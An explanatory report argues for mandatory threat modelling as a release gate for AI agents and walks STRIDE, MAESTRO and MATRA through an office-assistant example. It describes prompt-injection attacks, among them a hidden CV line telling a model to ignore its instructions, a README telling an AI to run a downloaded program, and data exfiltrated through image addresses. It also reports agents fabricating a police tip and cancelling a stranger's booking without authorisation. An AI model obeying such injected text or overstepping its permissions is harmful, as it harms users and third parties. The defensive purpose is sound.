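# Security threat modelling as a release gate for AI agents

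## What threat modelling, AI agents and release gates are

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out, before a system goes into use, who could attack or misuse it, how, and what its makers will do about it. The written result, called a threat model, describes the system, what could go wrong, the countermeasures the team has chosen and the risk that remains. Microsoft's engineers did much of the early work on ordinary software, starting in about 1999.

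The proposal applies threat modelling to AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions as well as produce text. It would require that, before a developer releases a highly capable agent, the analysis has been done and reviewed and the developer has acted on it. A release gate is a required check that can stop or delay a release.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces their wording to work between 2006 and 2014. He and fourteen other practitioners later opened the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a short statement of principles, with a version of these questions (Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues). The questions are easiest to follow when applied to an ordinary system, such as a gym's website where members book classes.

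- "What are we working on?" A sketch will do: the members' browsers, the web server, the database of names and reservations, and the requests that pass between them.
- "What can go wrong?" One member could send the server a request that cancels another member's place.
- "What are we going to do about it?" The server will check, at every cancellation, that the person logged in owns the booking.
- "Did we do a good enough job?" A tester logs in as one member, tries to cancel a stranger's booking, and then looks at whether the team considered every other request the server accepts.

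Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen the whole product, including parts that are hard to change, instead of analysing the piece in front of it. "Going to do about it" covers more than repairs. A team can mitigate a risk (add the ownership check), eliminate it (stop collecting photographs of members' identity cards, if nobody uses them), transfer it to another party, or accept it. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and a named person has to accept it.

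The Manifesto group introduced the words "good enough" with beginners in mind. Shostack himself asks only whether "we" did a good job, and he concedes that "good enough" is hard to assess. That difficulty matters more when a release depends on the answer.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or change records. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that supplies the tools, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The model and the software work in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks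 on agents, divides this loop into planning, choosing a tool, executing the step and updating the state. The result of each step is added to the text that the model reads next. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

Tools can turn a model's wrong output into a security event. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was an invented eyewitness account, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

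The paragraph became a false entry in the records of a murder inquiry because the AI agent could submit it through a web form. In a chat window, it would have been a bad answer that a reader could ignore. The damage was slight because the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who heard about it from Anthropic in October.

Nobody had attacked the system, so the second of the four questions, what can go wrong, also has to cover the agent's own conduct. NIST lists three sources of risk specific to these systems: hostile inputs or training data, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

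### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the most common form of the hostile-input problem. An attacker places text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's tool. The developer instructs an LLM to score each CV against the job's requirements, and the software pastes the CV below that instruction. A candidate can attack this tool without access to the recruiter's system, by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

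David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because security professionals kept mistaking this for SQL injection, an older problem that is easier to solve. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into, say, a search box, and a badly written program inserts it into its own query, so the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with empty slots and supplying the user's text separately as values for those slots. The database engine then cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever it contains.

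An LLM has no separate slots for instructions and data. The developer's instruction and the candidate's CV reach it as one run of tokens, and it predicts what comes next from all of them together. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, train the model to prioritise the real instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but the markers are only more tokens, and the training shifts probabilities without creating a barrier. Phrase lists fail because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

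David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. There is no proof of this, but the record of broken defences is enough reason for anyone deciding on a release now to plan for such defences to fail.

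The harm a successful injection can do depends on the model's tools. If the recruiter's model can only produce a score, the result is an undeserved interview. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a user asking a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands to find a popular project and set it up. In the project's introductory file, an attacker has written an instruction for any AI to download and run a program. The assistant may run it on the user's machine unless something outside the model blocks the command. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the tools directly.

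This also makes the last of the four questions harder to answer. One test can show that the gym's server refuses a stranger's cancellation request, and the server will refuse the same request tomorrow. An LLM's output varies between trials, so a defence that relies on the model offers statistical assurance at best, and that assurance is very uncertain, as an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine put it.

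### What makes a check a gate

Ordinary software has had gates of this kind for two decades. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the one Microsoft had adopted by then. A product team made threat models during design. Two to six months before completion, a central security team independent of the developers held a Final Security Review to judge whether the product was secure enough to ship.

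The reviewers interviewed the team and re-examined bugs that developers had first labelled as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. For major versions they also commissioned trial attacks. The review was meant to give top management a picture of how well the product would withstand attack. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and they thought it plainly infeasible to find every remaining vulnerability.

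Microsoft describes a release gate in which it reviews all threat models for accuracy and completeness before it releases any product. The review also covers the mitigation of unacceptable risks. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* says that a release gets approval only after a security manager and a privacy manager have verified each required task.

Advice, unlike a release gate, cannot block a release. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend threat modelling to anyone planning to deploy an agent. An operator can agree with this advice and still deploy an agent without following it.

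A record kept for auditors is harder to tell apart from a gate, because the paperwork can be identical. The practical test is whether a bad finding can delay the release. An audit record proves only that an analysis exists, since a team could write it the week after launch, or write it beforehand and change nothing. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* ranks "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance".

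Monitoring starts after a system passes the release gate. It shows what the system does, including things that nobody foresaw, but by then the harm may have happened. The gate and monitoring work together. For example, Microsoft's review of a new service checks that the service is already connected to the company's monitoring and incident response. Monitoring is also one way to find escaped flaws, which are flaws that passed the gate and were discovered only after release.

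For an AI agent, "release" should arguably mean the first time it can act on live systems that belong to other people. The Philadelphia tip came from a developer's automated testing, so a gate that applied only to customer launches would not have covered it.

### Three things people call a threat model

Here, "threat modelling" means analysing the security of one deployed system, including the specific agent, its tools, the sources it reads and the users it acts for. The phrase has two other uses in AI, which cause confusion.

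AI companies also use the term in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In these frameworks, a threat model is a catastrophic scenario, such as someone using a model to develop a biological weapon. Some scenarios don't centre on a person who intends harm. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) dealt with harmful actions a model might take autonomously, and set aside "threat models where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Threat models of this kind concern what a model could cause in the wider world, and they need not cover any particular product's permissions or data.

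In research papers, a threat model is the set of assumptions made about the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an attacker who controls web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent encounters, but who has no access to the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of attacker, from an outsider who can only send prompts to an insider who can edit the configuration. These assumptions determine which attackers a result applies to, since a defence that works against someone who writes web pages may do nothing against someone who can rewrite the agent's instructions.

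A developer whose threat models cover only weapons scenarios can truthfully call them extensive without ever having asked whether its email agent could forward the payroll to a stranger. NIST kept these subjects separate in its request for information, which sought evidence on the security of agents and excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

### Threats, flaws and how to score an analysis

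A threat is a way a system could be harmed, whether or not the weakness it depends on is present. A flaw is a weakness that is present in the design, code or configuration.

A real incident resembles the gym website example. In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew, fourth on the waiting list for a class, asked his AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. It then told him that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the message. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the agent could not reverse what it had done.

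Every booking system faces the threat that one member might cancel another's place. In this system, the missing check was a flaw. Even with the check, the threat would still belong in the threat model, with the check listed as its countermeasure. The flaw was in ordinary web software, so a threat model of the agent would need a separate entry for actions against third parties that the user never approved.

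A team can list threats from a drawing of the system before writing any code, but finding flaws in the code requires examining what the team built. Lipner and Howard used the list of threats to direct testers and code reviewers to the places that deserved the most attention.

Precision and recall measure how good a list of threats is. Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall is the share of existing threats that the analysis found. Suppose the gym's website faces exactly ten threats, and three teams analyse it.

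| Team | Threats reported | Valid ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Exhaustive | 40 | 10 | 10/40 = 25% | 10/10 = 100% |

The cautious team misses eight threats but doesn't waste anyone's time. The exhaustive team misses none, but engineers have to work through thirty false entries, which delays the release.

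Recall can also be calculated for flaws, and the figure may be quite different. Suppose the site lacks a countermeasure for three of the ten threats, and the ordinary team's six valid entries include only one of those three. The team's recall is then 60% for threats and 33% for flaws.

In the example, somebody knows that there are ten threats. Nobody has the full list for a real system, so a reviewer at a release gate can measure precision by checking each entry but can only estimate recall.

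## How a threat model of an AI agent is made

Suppose a company gives an employee an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent reads the employee's incoming email and the documents that colleagues and suppliers share. It also files expense claims and sends email from the employee's address.

### Assets and the drawing

Before anyone thinks about attacks, the team lists what it wants to protect. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends this order, and recommends including abstract assets such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. For the office assistant, the list might read:

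- the contents of the mailbox and the shared documents, among them a payroll spreadsheet
- the company's money, which the expense system pays out
- the employee's good name, since recipients believe email from that address
- the credentials that open the mailbox, the documents and the expense system
- the assistant's own instructions, and the notes it keeps between tasks

Microsoft also suggests writing down what the system must never do. This assistant must never send payroll data outside the company or submit a claim that the employee hasn't seen.

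The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article on the STRIDE checklist by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, and interactors are the people and systems at the edges. Data flows are the arrows between them. A dotted line marks each trust boundary.

A first sketch might have one arrow from an outside sender to the mailbox and another from the assistant to the expense records. Hernan and colleagues' rules of thumb show what is missing. Data can't get from a person to a disk without a program in between, so the sketch needs a mail server. Every store also needs a reader, so the sketch needs the finance clerk who pays the claims. Leaving out the clerk matters because the clerk is the last person who could stop a false claim.

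The corrected drawing has eleven elements, not counting the arrows:

- **Interactors:** the employee, the finance clerk (who can also consult the log), and the correspondents, meaning everyone else who can write to the mailbox or the shared documents.
- **Processes:** the office server that handles mail and documents, the model, the agent software and the expense system.
- **Data stores:** mail and documents, the assistant's notes, the expense records, and a log of the assistant's actions.

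When the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the agent software fetches the email, adds it to the standing instructions and the notes, and passes all of it to the model. The model returns text. If that text calls for a tool, the agent software carries out the call, for example by sending a message through the office server or submitting a claim to the expense system.

The team draws a trust boundary between the correspondents and the office server, because strangers' text comes in there and confidential data could go out. It draws another between the agent software and the expense system, where a request can turn into a payment. A third boundary, which ordinary software lacks, runs between the model and the agent software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as an untrusted code generator, so something has to check its output before the software acts on it. Microsoft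 also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, because that step combines the supplier's text with the employee's instructions.

### STRIDE, element by element

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. Tampering is changing data or a system without permission, and repudiation is doing something and then plausibly denying it. Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who shouldn't see it, and denial of service is making a system unavailable to its users. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that nobody granted.

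Some threat types don't apply to some elements. Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six types, data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors for spoofing and repudiation. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 blog post, adds repudiation for data stores. Logs are the usual evidence against a false denial, so an attacker may flood or falsify them.

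By the rules in Hernan's article, the office assistant's four processes raise 24 questions, its four stores 12 and its three interactors 6. That makes 42 questions before anyone looks at an arrow. Many have dull answers. The grid is still useful because it makes the team ask about things like the notes file, which hardly looks like a target. These are some of the entries that would go into the written threat model:

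| Element | Type | Threat | Countermeasure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondents | Spoofing | A stranger poses as the employee's manager and asks for a file | The office server verifies the sending domain | A stolen account passes the check |
| Text sent to the model | Tampering | Hidden instructions in an email tell the assistant to forward the payroll file | The agent software labels outside text as untrusted and sends mail only to approved addresses | Some injections succeed, and an approved supplier could still receive the file |
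| Notes | Tampering | The assistant saves an attacker's instruction as a "preference" and follows it weeks later | The employee confirms each new note | The employee confirms without reading |
| Model | Elevation of privilege | A supplier's text uses the employee's access to open other documents | The agent software opens only documents that the employee picked for the task | The picked documents remain exposed |
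| Expense system | Tampering | The assistant misreads a receipt and claims €480 for a €48 dinner | The employee approves each claim | The employee misses the error |
| Log | Repudiation | The employee disowns a claim that the assistant filed | The log records the assistant under its own identity | The log can't explain why the model acted |
| Agent software | Denial of service | An email sets off an endless series of tool calls | The software caps the steps per task | A capped task stays unfinished |

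The head of finance might sign for the residual risk from misread receipts, for instance, and the head of personnel for the payroll file.

### Where STRIDE strains

The 2007 Microsoft post says, "For a given design, the threats against that design are static". This held well enough for ordinary software, so a team could finish the drawing, work through the grid and rely on the result until somebody changed the design.

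The model in the office assistant fits more than one place in the grid. It is a process because it runs. It also holds the standing instructions and whatever it has just read, and a correspondent may be able to get that material out by asking for it, as if from a data store. Because it chooses whom to write to, it also resembles an interactor that somebody could deceive. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (Bishop Fox, 2026) argues that STRIDE still works but that AI breaks the assumption of fixed roles. That seems right. A team can still ask all six questions about the model, but it has to ask them once for each of the three roles.

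The trust boundaries also move while the assistant runs. When the employee asks for a list of the day's meetings, the model's output reflects only what the employee and the company have written. If the assistant then opens an invoice from a stranger, any later tool call may carry out the stranger's instructions, although the diagram still shows the same arrow between the model and the agent software. A careful team draws the diagram for the worst case and treats every tool call as hostile. Alternatively, the agent software can keep track of what the model has read and withdraw the permission to send email once outside text has entered the conversation.

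Prompt injection is also hard to classify. The stranger's email arrives exactly as written, perhaps under the sender's real name, so nobody has altered a message or faked an identity. The harm comes later, when the model acts on the email with the employee's rights. The table lists this under tampering, but elevation of privilege would fit as well. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry too much about such labels. The choice doesn't matter once the threat is on the list, but a team looking for altered messages may miss the threat altogether.

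The misread dinner receipt involves no attacker. STRIDE can cover it, because a wrong figure damages the integrity of the records, but asking "who could tamper with this?" would not lead a team to it.

### More categories, longer lists, layers

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy, which is to add a category to STRIDE, labelled A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion, which means corrupting the steps by which a model reaches a decision. The hidden instructions in the office assistant's mail would clearly have belonged in this category.

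ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three vision models each examine a diagram of the system and list threats, and a fourth model reconciles the lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the vision models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with computer-generated labels. Good results on this data show that the models reproduce those labels, which is weaker evidence than agreement with experts about real systems. Diagrams also leave out a good deal, and the vision models can't flag access that nobody drew, such as the assistant's access to the payroll folder.

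OWASP, a volunteer community, publishes free security guidance, including lists of threats to check a system against. *Threat Taxonomy*, a page in a public playbook, reproduces the fifteen entries in OWASP's basic list for agents as T1 to T15. The playbook continues the numbering to T47, with a warning that the later entries are its own, so a threat model that cites T19 is not citing OWASP.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced a shorter list and attached a known incident or exploit to most of its entries. The ten are:

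1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The office assistant works alone, so the team can rule out threats involving communication between agents and write down why. Goal hijack matches an entry already in the table. Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates it in *Agentic Security* with an email whose hidden text makes an assistant send a whole conversation to an attacker.

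The entry on trust matters more, because it shows a weakness in one of the table's countermeasures. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant relies on a poisoned memory entry and reports that a supplier's payment meets the policy requirements, so a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. The office assistant's table depends on the employee to approve each claim, but that approval gives little protection if the employee sees only the assistant's summary. The approval screen should show the original receipt next to the amount, and the agent software should put it there without going through the model.

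*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, describes MAESTRO, which divides an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | In the office assistant | A threat from Huang's lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger that changes its behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Notes and document search | Malicious content in the search pipeline |
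| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent software | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines it runs on | A compromised software image |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log and its alerts | Confidential data leaking through the log |
| 6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others | Access rules and any AI that enforces them | An attacker evading the security AI |
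| 7. Agent ecosystem | The people and services it deals with | Manipulation into misusing its tools |

The team breaks the system into these layers, works through each list, and looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. It then rates the risks, plans countermeasures, puts them in place and monitors the result.

MAESTRO's most useful addition is the search for threats across layers. *Case Studies*, in the same playbook, draws on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) for its example of an agent that handles expense claims. The model invents a rule, the policy search finds text that appears to support it, and the agent approves a claim because of both. In the office assistant, the model might decide that dinners under €100 need no receipt, and the search might return an old policy with similar wording. Someone who checked only the policy search would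 see it return a genuine company document. The same case includes two other threats that the office assistant's table lacks: identical receipts that get different decisions, and a search index that still holds last year's rules. These are plausible scenarios, not actual incidents.

STRIDE covers tampering, which includes poisoning a data store, so Huang goes too far in saying that it lacks the scope for threats such as data poisoning. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They then attacked the agent by replaying traffic to overload it and by falsifying the log file that served as its memory. The attacks delayed the agent's updates and raised its computing load. Both fit STRIDE's original categories, the first as denial of service and the second as tampering. MAESTRO's layers seem to give security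 engineers a reason to look at parts of the system they may not know well. Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together. *Overview*, the playbook's introduction, calls MAESTRO likely overkill for a single call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

### MATRA: from impact to likelihood

A team with a long list of threats still has to decide which to deal with first. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts by identifying which losses would do the most harm, then works backwards to the ways of causing them.

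Van hamme and colleagues use the example of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember things. They imagine a developer who runs an online booking business alone and instructs OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw also answers customers' support emails and can query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices. Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets and derive nine harmful scenarios, eight of which they rate as High impact.

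In the scenario they work through in most detail, a malicious customer steals other customers' records:

1. **Impact.** They rate it High because of the regulatory consequences of disclosing personal data.
2. **Attack tree.** The customer has to achieve two things: make the model follow planted instructions, and get the records out. Under each objective, the tree lists the available routes. Planted text can arrive in a support email. Records can leave through a network command, through an email, or through a Telegram reply containing an image whose web address has the data inside it. Telegram fetches such images automatically, so the data reaches the attacker's server without a click.
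3. **Likelihood of each route.** One lookup table compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route requires. The customer's capability is Low, but writing a deceptive email takes little skill, so the fit is High. A second table combines the fit with the chance that the route still works despite existing controls. No control stops the planted text, which makes that route High.
4. **Likelihood of the scenario.** The attacker will pick the easiest route, so each objective takes the rating of its likeliest route. Both objectives have to succeed, so the scenario takes the lower of their two ratings. Here both are High.
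5. **Risk.** Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, and risk is likelihood times impact. The result is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

They then put the agent's command tool in a sandbox (a sealed environment) with no network access. This closes the network-command route, but OpenClaw sends its emails and Telegram replies from outside the sandbox, so those routes stay open. The score stays at 9 because, under the easiest-route rule, one open route is enough to keep it there.

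If the developer restricts outgoing email to approved recipients and strips suspicious web addresses from replies, all the exits become Low. The chance of a successful injection is still High, because the agent has to read customers' email to do its job. The score therefore falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

| Scenario | Default | With the sandbox | With targeted controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals records | 9 | 9 | 3 (approved recipients, cleaned replies) |
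| A competitor overloads the database | 9 | 9 | 3 (limits on queries) |
| The agent corrupts bookings by mistake | 6 | 6 | 3 (read-only access) |

Least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a task needs, can lower a threat's score. In the example of the corrupted bookings, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of the database command and cancels paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues rate such a mistake as Moderately likely, which gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6. With read-only access, the wrong command can't run, and the score drops to 3.

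The correct command can't run either, though, so the developer would have to cancel the bookings by hand. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. That would keep the feature, but it would depend on the person's attention.

### An attack tree with numbers

MATRA's three grades are deliberately coarse. Probabilities show more clearly what a control achieves, provided everyone remembers where they came from. Here is a small tree for the office assistant, with invented figures for a single attempt:

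- **Goal: an outsider obtains the payroll file** (needs both branches)
  - **The model follows the outsider's instructions** (either route will do)
    - hidden text in an email: 20%
    - hidden text in a shared document: 10%
  - **The file leaves the company, once the model is obeying** (either route will do)
    - the assistant emails it: 50%
    - the assistant's reply contains an image address that carries the data: 30%

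When the outsider can use either of two routes, that branch of the attack fails only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that the model obeys is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%, and the chance that the file then leaves is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%. The outsider needs both branches to succeed, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding is 0.28 × 0.65 = 18.2%.

Now the company restricts outgoing email to approved addresses, and the chance that the email route works falls from 50% to 5%. The chance that the file leaves falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.7) = 33.5%, and the total risk falls to 9.4%. The restriction cuts the email route by nine-tenths but only halves the total risk, because the image route remains open.

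| Controls | Model obeys | File leaves | Total | MATRA's rule on the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 65% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Approved addresses | 28% | 33.5% | 9.4% | 20% |
| Approved addresses, and image route cut to 2% | 28% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Injection filter that halves both 20% and 10% | 14.5% | 65% | 9.4% | 10% |

The last column takes the highest likelihood in each branch and then the lower of those two. Restricting email therefore doesn't lower the result until the company also closes the image route, much as the OpenClaw score stayed at 9 in the sandbox. The rule can also underestimate risk. Ten independent routes at 10% each give an attacker a 65% chance of finding one that works, but the rule would report 10%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and they advise looking at the full set of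 routes as well.

The filter and the list of approved addresses each bring the total to 9.4%, but the list would probably stay effective longer. A reworded message can get past the filter, but rewording doesn't affect the list, which the agent software checks without using the model.

All these figures are for one attempt. If an outsider made ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be about 87% with no controls and about 18% with the 1.9% configuration. That 18% is roughly the probability of success in a single attempt with no controls. It is probably too high, because fixed rules make repeated attempts less independent, but a tree that doesn't state the number of attempts is still hard to interpret.

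### Which numbers are judgement

Microsoft, the MAESTRO playbook and MATRA all advise designers to expect the model to misbehave at times and to limit the damage with controls outside it. All three also cover failures that need no attacker. For the office assistant, they all lead to the same controls: approved addresses, narrow access and a person's approval before money moves.

MATRA scores a threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, so a severe but unlikely theft and a trivial but almost certain nuisance can both score 3. Microsoft warns against multiplying the two for systems with very many users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may then happen thousands of times a day. It would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. MATRA's method does little harm when one developer is comparing controls for one agent, but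 Microsoft's is safer for a product with millions of users.

The scores are mostly judgement. Van hamme and colleagues say that MATRA relies on experts to assign likelihoods, and small differences of opinion can change the result. In the stolen-records scenario, if an analyst thought that getting the data out took little skill, the fit would be High by MATRA's tables, and the final score with both controls would be 6 instead of 3. The score for the corrupted bookings depends on a similar choice. The impact table rates accidental corruption of the database as only Moderate, but MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact rating from any cause. With the Moderate rating, the default score would have been 4.

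OWASP's new list of risks to applications built on language models (2026) is the closest thing to a measured ranking, because OWASP checked its members' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or access than its task needs, is now third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition. The office assistant's team can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but not to estimate the 20% in their attack tree, which depends on their model, filters and correspondents.

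The team could measure that figure by sending the assistant a few hundred emails with hidden instructions and counting how often it follows them. Van hamme and colleagues likewise suggest using red-teaming benchmarks and operational logs to improve MATRA's likelihood estimates. The impact of a leaked payroll file will still be a matter of judgement, and the threat model should name the person who judged it.

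## The case for a mandatory gate, and how one is designed

The office assistant's threat model ends with two sign-offs, one from the head of finance for the risk of misread receipts and one from the head of personnel for risks involving the payroll file. Nothing yet obliges the company to write that document, or to keep the assistant switched off until both have signed. Advocates of a mandatory gate would add that obligation.

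### Why compel anyone

Part of their case is that insecure designs become harder to fix over time. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a handbook page from a company that makes tools for software developers, advises engineers to start early because correcting an insecure design "might be rather complex and even disruptive". If the office assistant files expense claims under the employee's identity, giving it an identity of its own might take a few days before launch. After a year, the expense system and the finance clerk's reports would both depend on there being a single identity, and nobody could work out who filed the old claims. Some damage can't be undone at all, such as a payroll file being emailed to a stranger.

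Saving money is a good reason to analyse a design early, but a weaker reason to make the analysis mandatory, because a company that benefits from it shouldn't need to be ordered to do it.

The permissions given to agents are a better argument for a mandatory gate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

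The key decision in this scenario came before launch, when somebody chose convenience over narrow access. Withdrawing a permission later takes minutes of technical work, but by then other systems depend on it. The scenario is also a warning to supporters of the gate, because the company did look at the permissions once. An agent has to go through the gate again whenever its access grows.

Then there are deadlines. The people who decide whether to hold a voluntary review are usually the people with a launch date, and most of the harm may fall on somebody else. Here is an example with invented figures:

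- A review delays the launch by two weeks, which costs the company €40,000.
- Without a review, the agent has a 2% chance of causing a €10 million incident in its first year. The company would bear €1 million of that, and customers and strangers the rest.
- The review halves the chance, to 1%.

The company's expected saving is 1% of €1 million, or €10,000, so it has a financial reason to skip the review. The expected saving for everyone is €100,000, two and a half times the cost of the review. If the company had to bear half the loss, its own saving would rise to €50,000 and it would hold the review voluntarily. The case for compulsion is therefore strongest where an agent can hurt people who never chose to use it, like the gym member who lost a reservation or the police who received an invented eyewitness account. A common rule also reduces the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because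 competitors have to wait too.

Microsoft reported fewer vulnerabilities in its products after it adopted its development lifecycle, but those products were ordinary software and the lifecycle included much more than threat modelling. A mandatory gate ensures that a team writes a threat model, but the team can do so in an afternoon and learn nothing from it. Most of the gate's design therefore consists of ways to catch such empty documents.

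The last argument for a gate is that it makes the company settle who is responsible for an agent's residual risk while that person can still refuse to accept it. The company carries that risk whether or not anyone has signed for it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, and it describes how hard it is to establish responsibility after something goes wrong. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment and each has only a partial log, investigators may be unable to tell which component or design choice caused it.

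The head of finance can sign to accept the loss of the company's own money, but nobody at the company can accept a risk on behalf of outsiders. If a risk could harm outsiders, a gate should require a countermeasure as well as a signature.

### Which agents trigger the gate

These arguments would not justify a full review of a chatbot that answers questions about the staff handbook. Microsoft also had to decide which ordinary software its security development lifecycle should cover, and it based the decision on what the software was exposed to, whatever its purpose. Lipner and Howard wrote that the lifecycle was mandatory for software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run inside organisations or connect to a network. Standalone products such as games for young children were exempt.

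Four properties can serve the same purpose for an agent. Autonomy is how much it can do before a person checks. Permissions determine what it can change and whether anyone could reverse the change. Data sensitivity depends on what it can read. Capability is how good the model is at getting around obstacles. Andrew's agent found that the gym's booking system lacked a check and exploited the gap, whereas a weaker model might have reported that the class was full.

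Capability is a difficult criterion because strong models can now find software flaws, so a simple threshold would put nearly every product built on them in the top tier, including the handbook chatbot. It makes more sense to count capability only where the agent can use it, usually by running code or reaching systems that the company doesn't control.

No regulator has set tiers of this kind for agents. The scheme below is one workable version.

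| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Answers questions from the staff handbook | Handles one employee's ordinary mail and prepares expense claims | Approves payments to suppliers |
| **Autonomy** | A person carries out every action | Takes routine steps alone, but a person approves major ones | Takes major steps without approval |
| **Permissions** | Read only | Limited changes, such as mail to approved addresses | Moves money, runs code on live systems or makes serious changes that nobody can reverse |
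| **Data** | Public or general | Ordinary business correspondence | Payroll, health records, or credentials for other systems |
| **Capability** | Any model without code execution or outside access | Code execution in a sandbox only | A model that can exploit software flaws, with open internet access |
| **Submission** | Short checklist and list of permissions | Full threat model and test results | The same, plus red-team results and a shutdown test |
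| **Reviewer** | An engineer from another team | The company's security team | The security team and an outside reviewer |
| **Who accepts residual risk** | Product manager | Head of the department that would bear the loss | A named executive |
| **Longest exception** | 90 days | 30 days | 14 days |

The most serious entry in any of the four property rows determines the agent's tier. The office assistant is in Tier 3 only because of the data row, which includes its access to the payroll spreadsheet. If the company removes that access, the assistant drops to Tier 2 and gets a lighter review. This also gives the team a reason to remove access that the assistant doesn't need.

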